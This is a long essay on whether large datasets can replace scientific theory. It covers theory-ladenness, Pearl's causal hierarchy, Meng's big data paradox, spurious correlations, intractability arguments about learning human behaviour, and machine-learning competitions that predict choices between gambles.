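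However, a rule's simplicity depends on the language used to describe it. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) notes that changing the programming language changes the complexity of any string by no more than a fixed amount. With a huge dataset that amount hardly matters, but with eight kinds of word it could determine which rule counts as simplest. Suppose the psychologist's vocabulary had a single term for "concrete, or abstract if long and rare". The strange rule at the bottom of the table would then be the shortest to state, and "remembers concrete words" would need a list of exceptions.

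Pereira's reply therefore needs a correction. A learner needs some constraint, but a mild, general preference for simple patterns may be enough, and that isn't a theory of any particular subject, such as memory or genomes. This only partly supports Anderson, because a simple pattern can still be a correlation that would disappear if somebody intervened.

### Growing a small tree

Philosophers often reply to Anderson that all observation depends on theory. Wolfgang Pietsch, in *Aspects of theory-ladenness in data-intensive science*, agrees that a science entirely free of theory is "absurd", but finds this reply too general to be useful. He asks instead which assumptions a particular method requires. One of his examples is the classification tree, which sorts cases by a series of questions.

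In a hypothetical memory test, a person hears twelve words and immediately recalls six. For each word, a psychologist notes whether it is among the last four, whether it is concrete and whether it is short. The person recalls all of the last four words, only one of which is concrete. Of the first eight, the person recalls the two concrete words and forgets the six abstract ones. Word length makes no difference.

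The algorithm measures uncertainty in bits. With six words recalled and six forgotten, there is one bit of uncertainty about whether any given word was recalled. For each variable, the algorithm then calculates how much uncertainty would remain, on average, if that variable's value were known.

| Variable | Uncertainty left (bits) | Uncertainty removed (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Among the last four? | 0.54 | 0.46 |
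| Concrete? | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| Short? | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The algorithm splits the words by position first, because position removes the most uncertainty. The last four words were all recalled, so they need no further split. The algorithm repeats the calculation for the other eight and finds that concreteness perfectly separates the recalled words from the forgotten ones. The finished tree amounts to the rule that the person recalls a word if it came near the end or is concrete.

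Nobody specified in advance that position matters, or how it combines with concreteness. This illustrates Pietsch's claim that such methods involve little "internal" theory, meaning assumptions about the causal structure of the thing under study. They do involve "external" theory, which concerns how researchers frame the problem. The psychologist decided to study recall, to record these three variables and to draw a line before the last four words, and somebody had to judge which words were concrete. If she hadn't recorded position, the algorithm could not have shown why the person recalled three abstract words and forgot six others.

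Pietsch thinks a tree can even identify causes, if researchers know enough beforehand. Their variables must include everything that might be relevant, their categories must suit the question, and their examples must cover all the relevant combinations. Everything else that matters must also stay the same. The tree then works like John Stuart Mill's method of difference, in which a researcher compares two cases alike in every respect but one.

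The requirement that everything else stay the same is easy to overlook. In 1966 Murray Glanzer and Anita Cunitz found that the last words on a list lose their recall advantage if people have to count for 30 seconds before recalling them. A decision tree trained only on immediate recall would not reveal this.

Pietsch admits that researchers rarely know everything on his list. The list also contains a lot of theory to call external. A psychologist who knew every variable that could affect memory, and had the right categories for them, would already have much of a theory of memory. Similarly, much progress in linguistics has consisted of finding categories, such as the phoneme, that make the patterns visible.

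Pereira is more persuasive about the value of quantity. He cites a 2009 article in which he, Alon Halevy and Norvig suggested that a billion or so examples often cover nearly everything a task requires, so a program can do without general rules. If the data include almost every case a program will have to handle, it hardly needs to generalise, and the no-free-lunch problem mostly goes away. This helps less with language, because speakers keep producing sentences nobody has said before.

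### Learning from raw recordings

Deep learning removes some of the choices that a tree requires. Termine, Ratti and Facchini (2024), in *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness*, give the example of programs that detect psychiatric disorders from brain scans. With older methods, researchers chose which features of a scan to measure. They might choose the thickness of the cortex because they already knew it was relevant to certain disorders. A convolutional network, the type designed for images, starts from the pixels and constructs its own features, which may mean nothing to a neuroscientist. Engineers can use the same type of network to tell cats from dogs or moles from melanomas.

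Epidemiologists can't work this way when they write equations for the spread of a disease. Their standard model divides people into those who can catch the disease, those who have it, and those who have recovered or died. People who recover never return to the first group, because the modellers assume they are immune. This assumption comes from immunology, and the modellers couldn't have written the equations without assuming something about whether people can be reinfected.

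Termine and colleagues call building a network "theory-indifferent", meaning that engineers can use a theory of the subject but don't have to. The designers of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, used knowledge of how proteins fold. Some psychologists have built theories of choice into networks that predict which gambles people will choose.

Even when engineers ignore theory, it can reach the network through the data. Termine and colleagues call this "theory-infection". In psychiatry, diagnoses are an obvious route, because a network that learns to recognise schizophrenia from scans depends on psychiatrists' decisions about who has it. If their category mixes several disorders, the network will reproduce the mixture.

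Scientists also need theory to make use of what a network has learned. Termine and colleagues describe a 2011 study in which Emidio Capriotti and Russ Altman trained a program to separate cancer-causing mutations from neutral ones, using 51 numbers for each mutation. They compared its results with a standard vocabulary of biological processes. The cancer-causing mutations were associated with terms such as "growth", which experiments had already linked to cancer. This let biologists see roughly what the program had learned and use it to explore as well as to classify.

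### Preparing the data

Before anyone can analyse data from many sources, somebody has to combine them. The philosopher Sabina Leonelli (2014), in *What Difference Does Quantity Make?*, studied this process in biologists' databases on fruit flies, a species of worm and a small plant. Curators convert results from different laboratories into a common format, often one dataset at a time. They record which strain of the organism and which instruments each result came from, because other biologists need this information to judge the result. They may also rank the quality of the evidence, sometimes on debatable grounds, such as the assumption that work on real organisms is more trustworthy than simulation.

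Curators then attach keywords so that biologists can find what they need. The curators want to leave the interpretation open, but Leonelli points out that their choice of keywords partly determines how people will use the data. Many biologists distrust the databases for this reason.

Much of biology never gets into the databases. Genome sequences are easy to include because laboratories produce them with standard machines, whereas data on behaviour and development are among the hardest to standardise. The databases also mostly contain work from rich, English-speaking laboratories. Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier advise people to use all the data instead of a sample, but what looks like all the data may be a sample that nobody chose deliberately, with biases that are hard to trace.

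Leonelli warns that biology may be unusual because its data come from so many kinds of work. Records of clicks or phone calls are much more uniform, and nobody has to reconcile the practices of hundreds of laboratories. Even so, engineers decided what the website or phone network would record. A click log, for example, includes the link a person chose but not the ones she read and rejected.

Researchers also have to choose how to analyse their data. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Jessey Wright's work on functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. Wright found that different analysis techniques reveal different patterns in the same scans. Neuroscientists can't tell from the scans alone which of these patterns bears on their question, so they have to decide that themselves.

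### Finding the pattern first

Canali and Ratti write in *Between quantity and quality* that philosophers who study data have mostly rejected the early claims about Big Data but still disagree about what difference more data make. The geographer Rob Kitchin offered one answer by contrasting a new empiricism with what he called data-driven science. The new empiricists believe that patterns are meaningful in themselves and that anyone who can read a statistic can therefore interpret them. Data-driven scientists use existing theory to decide what data to collect and which patterns to pursue, then test the hypotheses that the data suggest.

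Kitchin noted that the new empiricists usually take their examples from business. One retail chain searched twelve years of purchases for products that people bought together, changed its displays accordingly, and earned 16% more per shopping cart in the first month's trial. The chain started without a hypothesis, but it was testing one when it changed the displays. Social scientists usually want to know more than what patterns exist. A map of the languages used on Twitter may show where a city's ethnic communities live, but not how they came to live there.

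*The Fate of Explanatory Reasoning in the Age of Big Data* interprets Kitchin as valuing Big Data mainly for discovery (finding ideas worth testing) rather than justification (showing that they are right). It also argues that researchers need some causal knowledge before they can rely on a correlation even for prediction, because some correlations arise by chance.

Researchers' accounts of their own work don't fit neatly into Kitchin's contrast. Cowls and Schroeder (2015), in *Causation, Correlation, and Big Data in Social Science Research*, report interviews with 26 people, almost all academics. Many rejected Anderson's claim outright. The computer scientist David Jensen said that he laughs out loud when people announce the end of theory, and Jillian Wallis, a social scientist, said that nobody she works with is thinking of abandoning it.

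But others described something close to what Anderson recommended. Rich Ling, also a social scientist, said he digs around in the data for something interesting and attaches a theory to it afterwards. The psychologist James Pennebaker found that small words such as "I", "the" and "to" in American students' university applications were associated with how well the students later did. He had not picked the words in advance, and his team read the essays only afterwards, to see how they differed. Working without theory can also waste effort. Brent Hecht, who has degrees in geography and computer science, complained that computer scientists keep rediscovering that people who are close together interact more, which he thought geographers had probably known since the 1700s.

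The interviews are good evidence that some researchers look for patterns first and theories later, including in fields where people scoff at the idea of an "end of theory". They can't show how common this is, because Cowls and Schroeder deliberately sought out pioneers and, from more than 125 interviews, used the ones that dealt most directly with causation and correlation. The interviews also can't show whether the method produces reliable findings.

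People may also fail to mention assumptions they no longer notice. Andrew Schwartz, who studies the language of Facebook posts, said that his team lets "the data tell the story" instead of starting with a chosen set of words. But the team had already decided to group words that tend to occur together, and to treat people's posts as evidence of their psychology.

Anderson's version of theory-free science fails because a learner that favours no hypothesis over any other cannot generalise, and because people have to decide what to record and how to label it. A more modest version holds, in which engineers who know little about a subject can build a program that predicts it well without assuming anything about its causes, as long as the data contain the right information. For example, an engineer who knew nothing about memory could grow the decision tree showing that people are more likely to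 recall the last words on a list, but only if somebody had recorded the order of the words.

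## What more data cannot settle

Some questions require information that a dataset does not contain, and collecting more data of the same kind will not supply it. Mathematicians and statisticians have worked out several cases precisely, though some of their theorems prove less than people have claimed.

### Seeing and doing

Suppose psychologists record whether each child in a huge sample hears many number words at home and whether the child later passes a counting test. Half of the children hear many number words, and 80% of them pass, compared with 20% of the other half. One possible explanation, model A, is that hearing number words helps children learn to count.

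In model B, hearing number words has no effect on whether the child passes. A hidden factor, perhaps some combination of genes and family circumstances, determines both how much a family talks about numbers and whether the child passes. The model has four kinds of family.

| Share of children | Hears many number words? | Passes the test? |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | yes | yes |
| 10% | yes | no |
| 10% | no | yes |
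| 40% | no | no |

Model A produces the same shares, so the two models predict the same observations however many children are studied. Their predictions differ about what would happen if a programme got every family to use many number words. In model A, the pass rate would rise from 50% to 80%. In model B, every entry in the middle column would change to "yes" but the last column would stay the same, so 50% of the children would still pass.

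*The Deluge of Spurious Correlations in Big Data* (Calude and Longo, 2016) cites a 1992 study of 56,000 students, which found that those who drank more had lower grades. Perhaps alcohol damages thinking, or hungover students miss classes, or students who are failing drink to forget about it. Surveying another 56,000 students about their drinking and grades would not help anyone choose between these explanations.

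In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), Pearl sorts questions about the world into three levels. The lowest level concerns what we can expect after seeing something, such as how likely a disease is when a patient has a certain symptom. The middle level concerns what would happen if we did something, such as whether taking an aspirin would relieve a headache. The top level concerns what would have happened if things had been different, such as whether a headache that went away after an aspirin would have gone away without it.

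Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, proved that answers at one level almost never determine the answers at the level above. They describe the world with a structural causal model, which has three parts:

- the variables that researchers observe;
- background variables that they do not observe, with a probability for each combination of values;
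- a rule for each observed variable, which computes its value from some of the other variables.

An intervention replaces one of a model's rules with a fixed value and leaves the others alone. According to the causal hierarchy theorem, almost any such model has a rival that matches it on everything at one level but differs from it at the next. "Almost any" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over the possible models has zero probability of being an exception.

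Every causal model, without exception, has a rival that matches it on what we would observe but differs on what would happen if we intervened. If the variables in a model depend on each other, Bareinboim and colleagues build the rival the way model B was built above, by making one hidden factor responsible for everything. If the variables are unrelated, they add a dependence that observation cannot reveal. In one of their examples, patients come in four equally common kinds. Two kinds recover whether or not they are treated, and doctors treat only one of them. The third kind is treated and dies anyway. The fourth is untreated and dies, but treatment would have saved it. Half of the treated patients recover and so do half of the untreated ones, so the data show no correlation between treatment and recovery. Yet treating everyone would raise the recovery rate from 50% to 75%.

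Even a perfect randomised trial may not show how a treatment affects individual patients. Suppose that half of the patients recover in both the treated and untreated groups. The treatment may do nothing, or it may save half of the patients and kill the other half. A treated patient who died would have died anyway in the first case, but would have recovered without the treatment in the second. Similarly, a teaching method with no average effect might help half of a class and confuse the rest.

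Bareinboim and colleagues add that no amount of computing time, memory or data will let someone limited to the language of a lower level answer questions at a higher one. This mathematical result directly contradicts Anderson.

### What observation can do with help

Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading their theorem as proof that nobody can learn causes from observations. The theorem shows that researchers also need some assumption about the causes, and the assumption can be quite mild. If counting practice and memory span are unrelated among children, but each is correlated with scores on a counting test, then the scores can't be causing both, because practice and memory would then be correlated. This argument assumes that no two influences cancel out exactly. The patients in the example above violate that assumption, but exact cancellation should be rare. *A Topological Perspective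 on Causal Inference* (2021) notes that researchers sometimes justify their causal assumptions with expert knowledge, which is the kind of theory Anderson wanted to discard.

The simplest remedy is to run an experiment. If psychologists picked 100 families at random and got them to use more number words, about 80 children would pass if model A were right and about 50 if model B were. Chance would hardly ever hide a difference that large. An experiment on a hundred children can therefore settle a question that observing a billion children cannot. The theorem limits what people can learn from observation alone, whatever the size of the dataset. Very large datasets can also contain experiments, and internet companies run them on millions of users.

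Besides watching, children drop things, pull things and ask for things, and see what happens. An empiricist about the mind who thinks children learn causes from experience can point to these small experiments, so the theorem doesn't refute that view.

### Pearl's case against radical empiricism

Pearl's criticism extends beyond passive observation. He describes a lecturer who told an approving audience that all knowledge comes from observed data, either directly or through culture or genes. If so, Pearl writes, engineers might start with a simple network about as clever as an amoeba, let it interact with the world and mutate, and eventually get an Einstein. He accepts that this may describe evolution fairly but thinks it is a bad research strategy, for three reasons.

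Pearl's first reason for using causal models is speed. Trial and error is slow, as in evolution, where most mutations are useless or harmful, and people often have to act on very little data. When COVID-19 broke out, the data were so sparse and unreliable that decisions had to rest mainly on existing models of how epidemics spread. Such models also help researchers decide which data to collect next. Pearl's second reason is that a machine has to store its knowledge in some form, and some forms cannot be used to answer questions about interventions, whatever data went into them. Finally, people think in terms of cause and effect, so a machine that gives them advice or explanations has to use those terms.

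The first and last of these are good practical reasons to use causal models, but they don't show that a machine couldn't learn one from experience. The second reason is closer to the causal hierarchy theorem. It rules out a machine that stores only correlations, but not one that works out causal relations for itself. Evolution isn't passive observation either, because organisms act and then survive or die as a result.

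Pearl and Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, discussed whether causal reasoning is just one more inductive bias that a learning machine might have, or whether machine learning should aid causal inference. Pearl takes the second view. He compares searching for causes to looking for a needle in a haystack, which he thinks is probably impossible for someone who has never seen a needle.

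### What an adaptable machine must know

Richens and Everitt (2024), both at Google DeepMind, proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that a machine that keeps making good decisions when the world changes must have learned a causal model, regardless of its design or training. They started from the machine's good decisions rather than asking whether a learner can get from data to causes.

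The number-word example illustrates the proof. Suppose a machine can bet that a child will pass the counting test, and the bet is worthwhile only if the chance of passing is above 65%. The machine has no data on which children hear many number words. Without the programme the chance is 50%, so it shouldn't bet. Now suppose the programme reaches a growing share of families, chosen at random. In model A, the chance of passing rises steadily towards 80%, crossing 65% when the programme has reached half of the families. In model B, it stays at 50%.

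A machine that always bets correctly will therefore start betting at the halfway point in model A and never start in model B. An outsider can find out which model is true by varying the programme and watching whether the machine starts betting. She can also calculate the 80%, because the machine would start at a different point if the figure were different. Richens and Everitt generalise this procedure to recover the whole network of causes behind the outcome by which the machine's decisions are judged, including causes the machine cannot observe. They do this using the best decisions under every mixture of such changes.

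If the machine's decisions are only slightly worse than the best possible ones, the recovered probabilities are only slightly wrong, and the error grows in proportion to the shortfall. But some weak causal links may not be recovered. Richens and Everitt also proved the converse, that a good enough causal model is sufficient for good decisions after such changes.

The proof makes demanding assumptions. The machine must cope with changes to every relevant variable, and it is told which change has occurred. Its decisions must not affect the outcome by altering the environment, so the proof covers a bet on a child's test result but not a decision to teach the child. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites later work that extends the result to decisions with such effects. Like the causal hierarchy theorem, the result has vanishingly rare exceptions, which occur in finely tuned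 environments.

This is the best defence of black boxes against Pearl. If a network adapts well enough, it contains causal knowledge that nobody put there and that somebody could in principle extract. Richens and Everitt mention a study which found that AlphaFold's success had not improved anyone's understanding of protein chemistry. They suggest that researchers could extract an explanation from such a system if it were robust enough. The same would apply to Hornstein's imaginary program if it could predict speakers' judgements under every relevant intervention.

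But Richens and Everitt point out that a machine can't learn a causal model that its training data don't determine, so the theorem doesn't support relying on observation alone. A network trained only on the original survey of children could not learn whether to bet after the programme began. It might choose correctly if its inductive bias happened to favour the true model, but more survey data would not improve its chances.

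### Large samples that mislead

Even a question about plain facts, with no causes involved, can defeat a very large dataset if the people in it differ from those who are missing. In 2018 the statistician Xiao-Li Meng published a formula for the size of the resulting error. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) applies it to a poll for the 2024 US presidential election. The formula is

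error = *ρ* × √((1 − *f*)/*f*) × *σ*

where the error is the average answer in the sample minus the average in the whole population. The fraction of the population that responds is *f*, and *σ* is the standard deviation of everyone's answers, which measures how much people differ. The remaining term, *ρ*, is the correlation between whether people respond and what their answer is.

Suppose a survey gets answers from 1% of the Americans who were eligible to vote in 2016, or about 2.3 million people, on a yes-or-no question that splits eligible voters evenly. Suppose also that *ρ* is 0.005, a tiny correlation that would arise if 1.05% of the people who would say yes responded and 0.95% of those who would say no did. The square root in the formula is about 9.95 and *σ* is 0.5, so the error is 0.005 × 9.95 × 0.5, or about 0.025. The survey's estimate of the share who would say yes is therefore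 52.5% instead of 50%.

A random sample of *n* people has a typical error of *σ*/√*n*. Setting this equal to Meng's error gives *n* = *f*/((1 − *f*)*ρ*²), or about 404, so the 2.3 million responses are about as accurate as 400 random ones. Population size doesn't appear in this formula, so a 1% sample of a country ten times as large would be no more accurate.

If the analysts treat their sample as random, they will report a margin of error of less than a tenth of a percentage point around a figure that is off by two and a half points, and they may not notice anything wrong. Meng called this the Big Data Paradox: "The bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves." If *f* and *ρ* stay the same, the ratio of the actual error to the reported margin grows with the square root of the sample size.

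Something like this happened in India in 2021. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) compares two surveys of how many adults had received a first dose of COVID-19 vaccine with figures from CoWIN, the government's vaccination system. Both surveys overestimated the number. The larger survey typically had about 25,000 responses and the smaller one 2,700, but the smaller survey was more accurate.

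Meng's formula is an algebraic identity, so it holds for any sample without further assumptions. The figure of 400 depends entirely on the assumed correlation, which nobody can calculate from the sample alone. In India, researchers could measure it because they had official figures for comparison. Such figures usually don't exist, and if they did, few people would run the survey.

Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier's advice to use all the data answers Meng when researchers can follow it. With the same correlation, a survey that reached half the population would be as informative as 40,000 random responses, and one that reached 99% would be as informative as almost four million. But cognitive scientists usually want to know about people in general, including those who will never visit a website or take part in a study. They may also want to know about all the sentences that people could say. No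 dataset contains more than a tiny fraction of these people or sentences.

Analysts can also give more weight to groups that rarely respond. This helps correct for characteristics they have measured, such as age, but not for those they haven't. Bias matters less when researchers ask about a difference instead of a level. If a survey overstates the vaccination rate by three percentage points every month, it still measures the monthly increase correctly. If psychologists randomly assign volunteers to two ways of studying, they get a fair comparison for people like the volunteers, although it may not hold for others. Collecting more data doesn't by itself provide any of these remedies. A similar problem, which psychologists call dataset bias, has arisen with choices13k, a large collection of people's choices between gambles.

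### Correlations that arise by chance

A thousand variables form 499,500 pairs. Suppose none of the variables is related to any other, and an analyst reports every correlation strong enough to occur by chance only once in a thousand times. She should expect to report about 500, all of them meaningless. With ten thousand variables, she should expect to report about 50,000.

Calude and Longo tried to turn this familiar hazard into a general proof against Anderson. They begin with Ramsey theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how large a collection must be before it is certain to contain some pattern. Any group of six people, for example, includes three who all know each other or three who are all strangers. Similarly, each of the 512 possible strings of nine zeros and ones has the same digit at three evenly spaced positions. The eight-digit string 01100110 avoids this pattern, but adding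 a 0 at the end puts a 0 at positions 1, 5 and 9, and adding a 1 puts a 1 at positions 3, 6 and 9.

Bartel van der Waerden proved that the same is true of longer patterns if the string is long enough. Calude and Longo conclude that every sufficiently large database contains regularities that are due only to its size, even if coin tosses produced the data. They call a correlation spurious if it appears in a randomly generated database. They point out that almost all long strings have a Kolmogorov complexity close to their length, and so count as random. A file compressor might shorten a typical file by 13.6%, but the chance that any program could shorten a random 2,048-bit string that much is below 1 in 10⁸². They infer that the overwhelming majority of correlations are spurious.

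The theorems are correct, but this conclusion doesn't follow from them. The patterns they guarantee are far too weak for an analyst to take seriously. A string of zeros and ones must be 1,132 digits long to guarantee the same digit at six evenly spaced positions, and a random string of that length will contain a great many such patterns anyway. Statistical tests are designed to detect patterns stronger than chance would produce. Calude and Longo also count every possible database equally in their claim about random strings, as the no-free-lunch theorems do, but real databases are far more orderly than most strings.

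They also object to prediction by analogy with the past. If 100 numbered balls start in one of two urns, and every second a ball chosen at random moves to the other urn, all the balls will eventually return to the first urn, but the average wait is 2¹⁰⁰ seconds, about three trillion times the age of the universe. A forecaster who waits for a complicated situation to repeat will usually wait too long, and the wait grows exponentially with the number of variables. This is a good objection to the hope that a billion examples will cover almost every case, but it doesn't apply to a forecaster who generalises. After watching the urns for a few minutes, she could predict that each will usually hold about 50 balls, without seeing the same arrangement twice.

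The physicist Sauro Succi and the chemist Peter Coveney also criticize Anderson in *Big Data: the End of the Scientific Method?* They rely on Calude and Longo, who they say proved that the ratio of true to false correlations falls steeply as a dataset grows. But Calude and Longo count random strings among all possible strings and don't calculate how many true correlations a real dataset contains.

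Whether more data does harm depends on whether it adds variables or observations. New variables add pairs, and so more chances for a coincidental correlation. With more observations of the same variables, coincidental correlations shrink, roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of people. The analyst can then use a much stricter threshold and still detect fairly weak correlations. If she divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of pairs, the new threshold is about one in ten million, and she has at most a 5% chance of reporting even one false correlation among the 499,500 pairs. The table gives the weakest correlation that would pass each threshold.

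| Number of people | Threshold of 1 in 1,000 | Threshold of 1 in 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 0.033 | 0.053 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0033 | 0.0053 |

With 100 people, the strict threshold would miss most of the correlations psychologists care about, but with 10,000, a true correlation of 0.1 would pass easily. The analyst could also keep the looser threshold and test her 500 findings on new people. She should then expect fewer than one to pass by chance.

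Succi and Coveney accept that correlations settle down as observations accumulate when the data follow a bell curve. But they argue that data from complex systems often don't, because events in these systems influence each other and extreme values are common. In a Lorentz distribution, for example, extreme values are so common that if human height followed one centred on 1.75 metres with a typical spread of 10 centimetres, about 3% of people would be taller than 2.75 metres. Halving an error normally takes four times as much data, but Succi and Coveney think it may take 256 times as much for some statistics that depend heavily on extreme values. This is a serious concern when studying financial crashes or posts that go viral, but not scores on a test marked out of 20, which cannot be extreme.

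Large samples of people have nearly the opposite problem. In 1966 the psychologists Paul Meehl and David Lykken compared 15 facts about some 57,000 high-school students in Minnesota, such as their religion, number of siblings and plans for college. All 105 pairs were related by the usual statistical standard, and 96% passed a threshold of one in a million. Chance can't explain so many correlations. Almost everything about people is connected, if only faintly and through long chains of shared causes. Passing a strict threshold shows that a correlation is real, but not whether intervening on it would help anyone.

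### Learning that would take too long

Even if the data contain everything a learner needs, finding the pattern may take too long. Computer scientists call a problem intractable if the time needed to solve it grows explosively with its size. If the time doubles with every extra bit of input, for example, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more bits.

In *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science* (2024), Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and colleagues argue that learning to behave like a human from data is intractable in this sense. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can draw as many examples of human behaviour as she likes, each pairing a situation with what a person did in it. She has to find a program, within a length limit, that picks a suitable behaviour only slightly more often than random guessing would, and her method may sometimes fail.

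*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) sets out the proof in order to criticise it. The proof starts from another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, in which someone receives examples with yes-or-no labels and a guarantee that either a short, fast program predicts every label or no program that short does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The task is to find out which. In 2022 Shuichi Hirahara proved that this task is at least as hard as a large family of problems for which most computer scientists believe no fast general method exists.

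Suppose Dr Ingenia had a fast method of learning human behaviour. Van Rooij and colleagues would give it the labelled examples and test the program it produced on new ones. If the program beat chance, a perfect one must exist; otherwise, none does. So her method would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is assumed to be impossible. They conclude that she has no such method, and that the AI systems people can build in the near future are "at best decoys" that do not capture human cognition.

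Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, found a gap in this argument. Dr Ingenia needs a method that works on human behaviour, but the proof requires one that works on any examples that a fast program can generate. Human behaviour is much more orderly than such examples need to be. Chess players, for instance, nearly always make legal moves. A method could exploit this order to learn human behaviour quickly, yet fail on the examples in Perfect-vs-Chance.

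He shows that the same reasoning would rule out things computers can already do. If one replaced "human behaviour" with "the labels in ImageNet", a well-known collection of photographs, the proof would imply that no computer could learn to recognise the objects in them, which networks have done since 2012. It would even imply that a computer couldn't learn to tell bright images from dark ones. Proving that a general problem is hard doesn't make every instance of it hard. For example, finding values that satisfy a long list of logical conditions is intractable in general, but easy if no condition involves more than two variables.

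Van Rooij and colleagues might answer that people can carry out almost any procedure, including ones whose results no learner could predict, such as encrypting messages with a key the learner doesn't have. Guerzhoy considers this true but uninteresting, because it shows only that a learner can't predict what depends on information it never receives. People also do complicated procedures on paper, and a learner that saw the intermediate steps would have a much easier task.

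Guerzhoy is right about the proof. He doesn't claim to have shown that learning human behaviour is tractable, and says nobody has proved it either way. Repairing the proof would require defining human-like behaviour mathematically and showing that no inductive bias makes it learnable in a reasonable time. That would be difficult because children do come to behave like human beings. A rationalist would say they manage it because so much is built in, which is compatible with the theorem. The theorem shows that a learner prepared to learn anything would be hopelessly slow. Without the right built-in preferences, a learner may therefore fail even when a short program fits the data perfectly. The no-free-lunch theorems don't give this reason for built-in preferences.

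Some of the same researchers have applied this kind of reasoning to cognitive scientists themselves. *intractability in cognitive science further problems for mechanism* (2025) summarises a paper by Patricia Rich, Ronald de Haan, Todd Wareham and van Rooij, which argues that even if psychologists had complete and error-free observations of behaviour, working out which mental processes produced it would still be intractable. This too is a claim about the general problem, so it doesn't show that any particular mental process is beyond discovery. Psychologists who already have good reason to consider only a few candidate processes can test each one, and may not need much data to do so.

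## Predicting choices between gambles

Psychologists have had a few well-developed theories of risky choice for decades. Since 2015 they have tested these theories against machine learning in open competitions and on increasingly large datasets. In these tests, each person picks between two gambles, usually with every payoff and probability written out. A model has to predict what share of people will pick each gamble, in pairs not used to build the model.

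*SimBench* (2025), a set of tests of how well language models can imitate people, quotes a typical problem. Machine A pays $26 with a probability of 95% and takes away $1 with a probability of 5%. Machine B pays $21 with a probability of 95% and $23 with a probability of 5%. Three theories, each an extension of the one before, give every gamble a value:

- Expected value is the average payoff in the long run, Σ *xp*, where *x* is a payoff and *p* its probability.
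- Expected utility, an idea that goes back to Daniel Bernoulli in the 1730s, is Σ *u*(*x*)*p*. The function *u* converts money into how much a person cares about it. It usually flattens out, since a second $20 matters less than the first.
- Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, uses Σ *u*(*x*)*π*(*p*). The function *π* converts probabilities into weights, because people tend to treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. Losses also count for more than gains of the same size.

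The table applies these theories to the two machines, using curves that Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992. A gain of *x* dollars is worth *x*^0.88, and a loss counts 2.25 times as much as an equal gain. A 95% chance gets a weight of about 0.79 and a 5% chance about 0.13.

| Theory | Machine A | Machine B | Better machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 24.65 | 21.10 | A |
| Expected utility | 16.59 | 14.63 | A |
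| Prospect theory, simple version | 13.65 | 13.64 | almost a tie |
| Prospect theory, cumulative version | 13.70 | 14.73 | B |

The last two rows differ because the weights in the simple version needn't add up to one. Machine B's weights add up to 0.92, so the simple version gives B a lower value than a certain $21 (which has a value of 14.57), even though B never pays less than $21. Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 cumulative version corrects this by giving full weight to the $21 that B always pays and applying the weight of 0.13 only to the extra value of getting $23.

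### The 2015 competition

Ido Erev and colleagues organised a competition in 2015 to predict choices of this kind. Their data came from 446 students at two Israeli universities, who between them faced 150 problems. Each student made 25 choices in every problem they faced, and after the first five choices they saw what both gambles had paid. Entrants trained their models on some of the problems and predicted the choices in the rest.

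The organisers scored each model by its mean squared error, the average squared difference between the predicted and actual shares of people choosing a gamble. Researchers often multiply this by 100, so a score of 1 corresponds to a typical error of ten percentage points.

The organisers also supplied their own model, BEAST (Best Estimate and Sampling Tools), which has no weighting curve for probabilities. It simulates thousands of people, each of whom compares the gambles' expected values and a few imagined outcomes of each gamble, with some random noise added. The imagined outcomes reflect four tendencies: to expect the worst, to treat all outcomes as equally likely, to care mainly about winning rather than losing, and to avoid immediate regret. In the example, machine A has the higher expected value, and anyone who chose B would usually regret it. But A's worst outcome is much worse than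 B's, and if all outcomes were equally likely, A would pay $12.50 on average and B $22. BEAST's simulated people would therefore disagree, as real people often do.

Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions*, collected scores for the 2015 problems, including some from later analyses.

| Model | Error × 100 | Typical miss (percentage points) |
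|---|---|---|
| Neural network, given only the gambles | 7.39 | 27 |
| Best of four standard machine-learning methods, given only the gambles | 5.52 | 23 |
| BEAST | 0.99 | 10 |
| Competition winner, a modified BEAST | 0.88 | 9 |
| Random forest, given measures based on BEAST | 0.87 | 9 |
| Network pretrained on BEAST's predictions | 0.53 | 7 |

This was a big victory for one psychological model, but hardly for psychology in general. No entry based on prospect theory, the most influential theory in the field, finished in the top ten.

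The last row of the table gives the result of Bourgin and colleagues' own method. They invented about 100,000 new problems, used BEAST to predict how people would choose in each, and trained a neural network to reproduce these predictions. They then adjusted the network slightly to fit the real choices. The first stage involved no new human data, so the improvement from 7.39 to 0.53 came mostly from psychological theory. Training on BEAST's predictions gave the network a suitable inductive bias, and adjusting it to the real choices corrected some of BEAST's mistakes.

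To test whether a larger dataset could replace pretraining, Bourgin and colleagues collected choices13k, a dataset of 242,879 judgements on 13,006 problems from paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. When trained on only 1% of the training problems, the pretrained network had an error of 1.6, compared with 3.9 for an otherwise identical network without pretraining. With all the training problems, the errors were 0.945 and 0.947. In this task, enough data could almost entirely replace what the network had gained from BEAST.

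### Networks built like theories

*Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues, 2021) used 9,831 of the problems to compare theories as well as to predict choices. Its neural networks could each represent a whole family of theories rather than one particular formula. For expected utility, for example, the network could learn any curve for *u*, but it had to multiply each utility by its probability and add up the results. If the best member of a family predicts worse than a less restricted network, psychologists can reject the whole family, including versions nobody has thought of.

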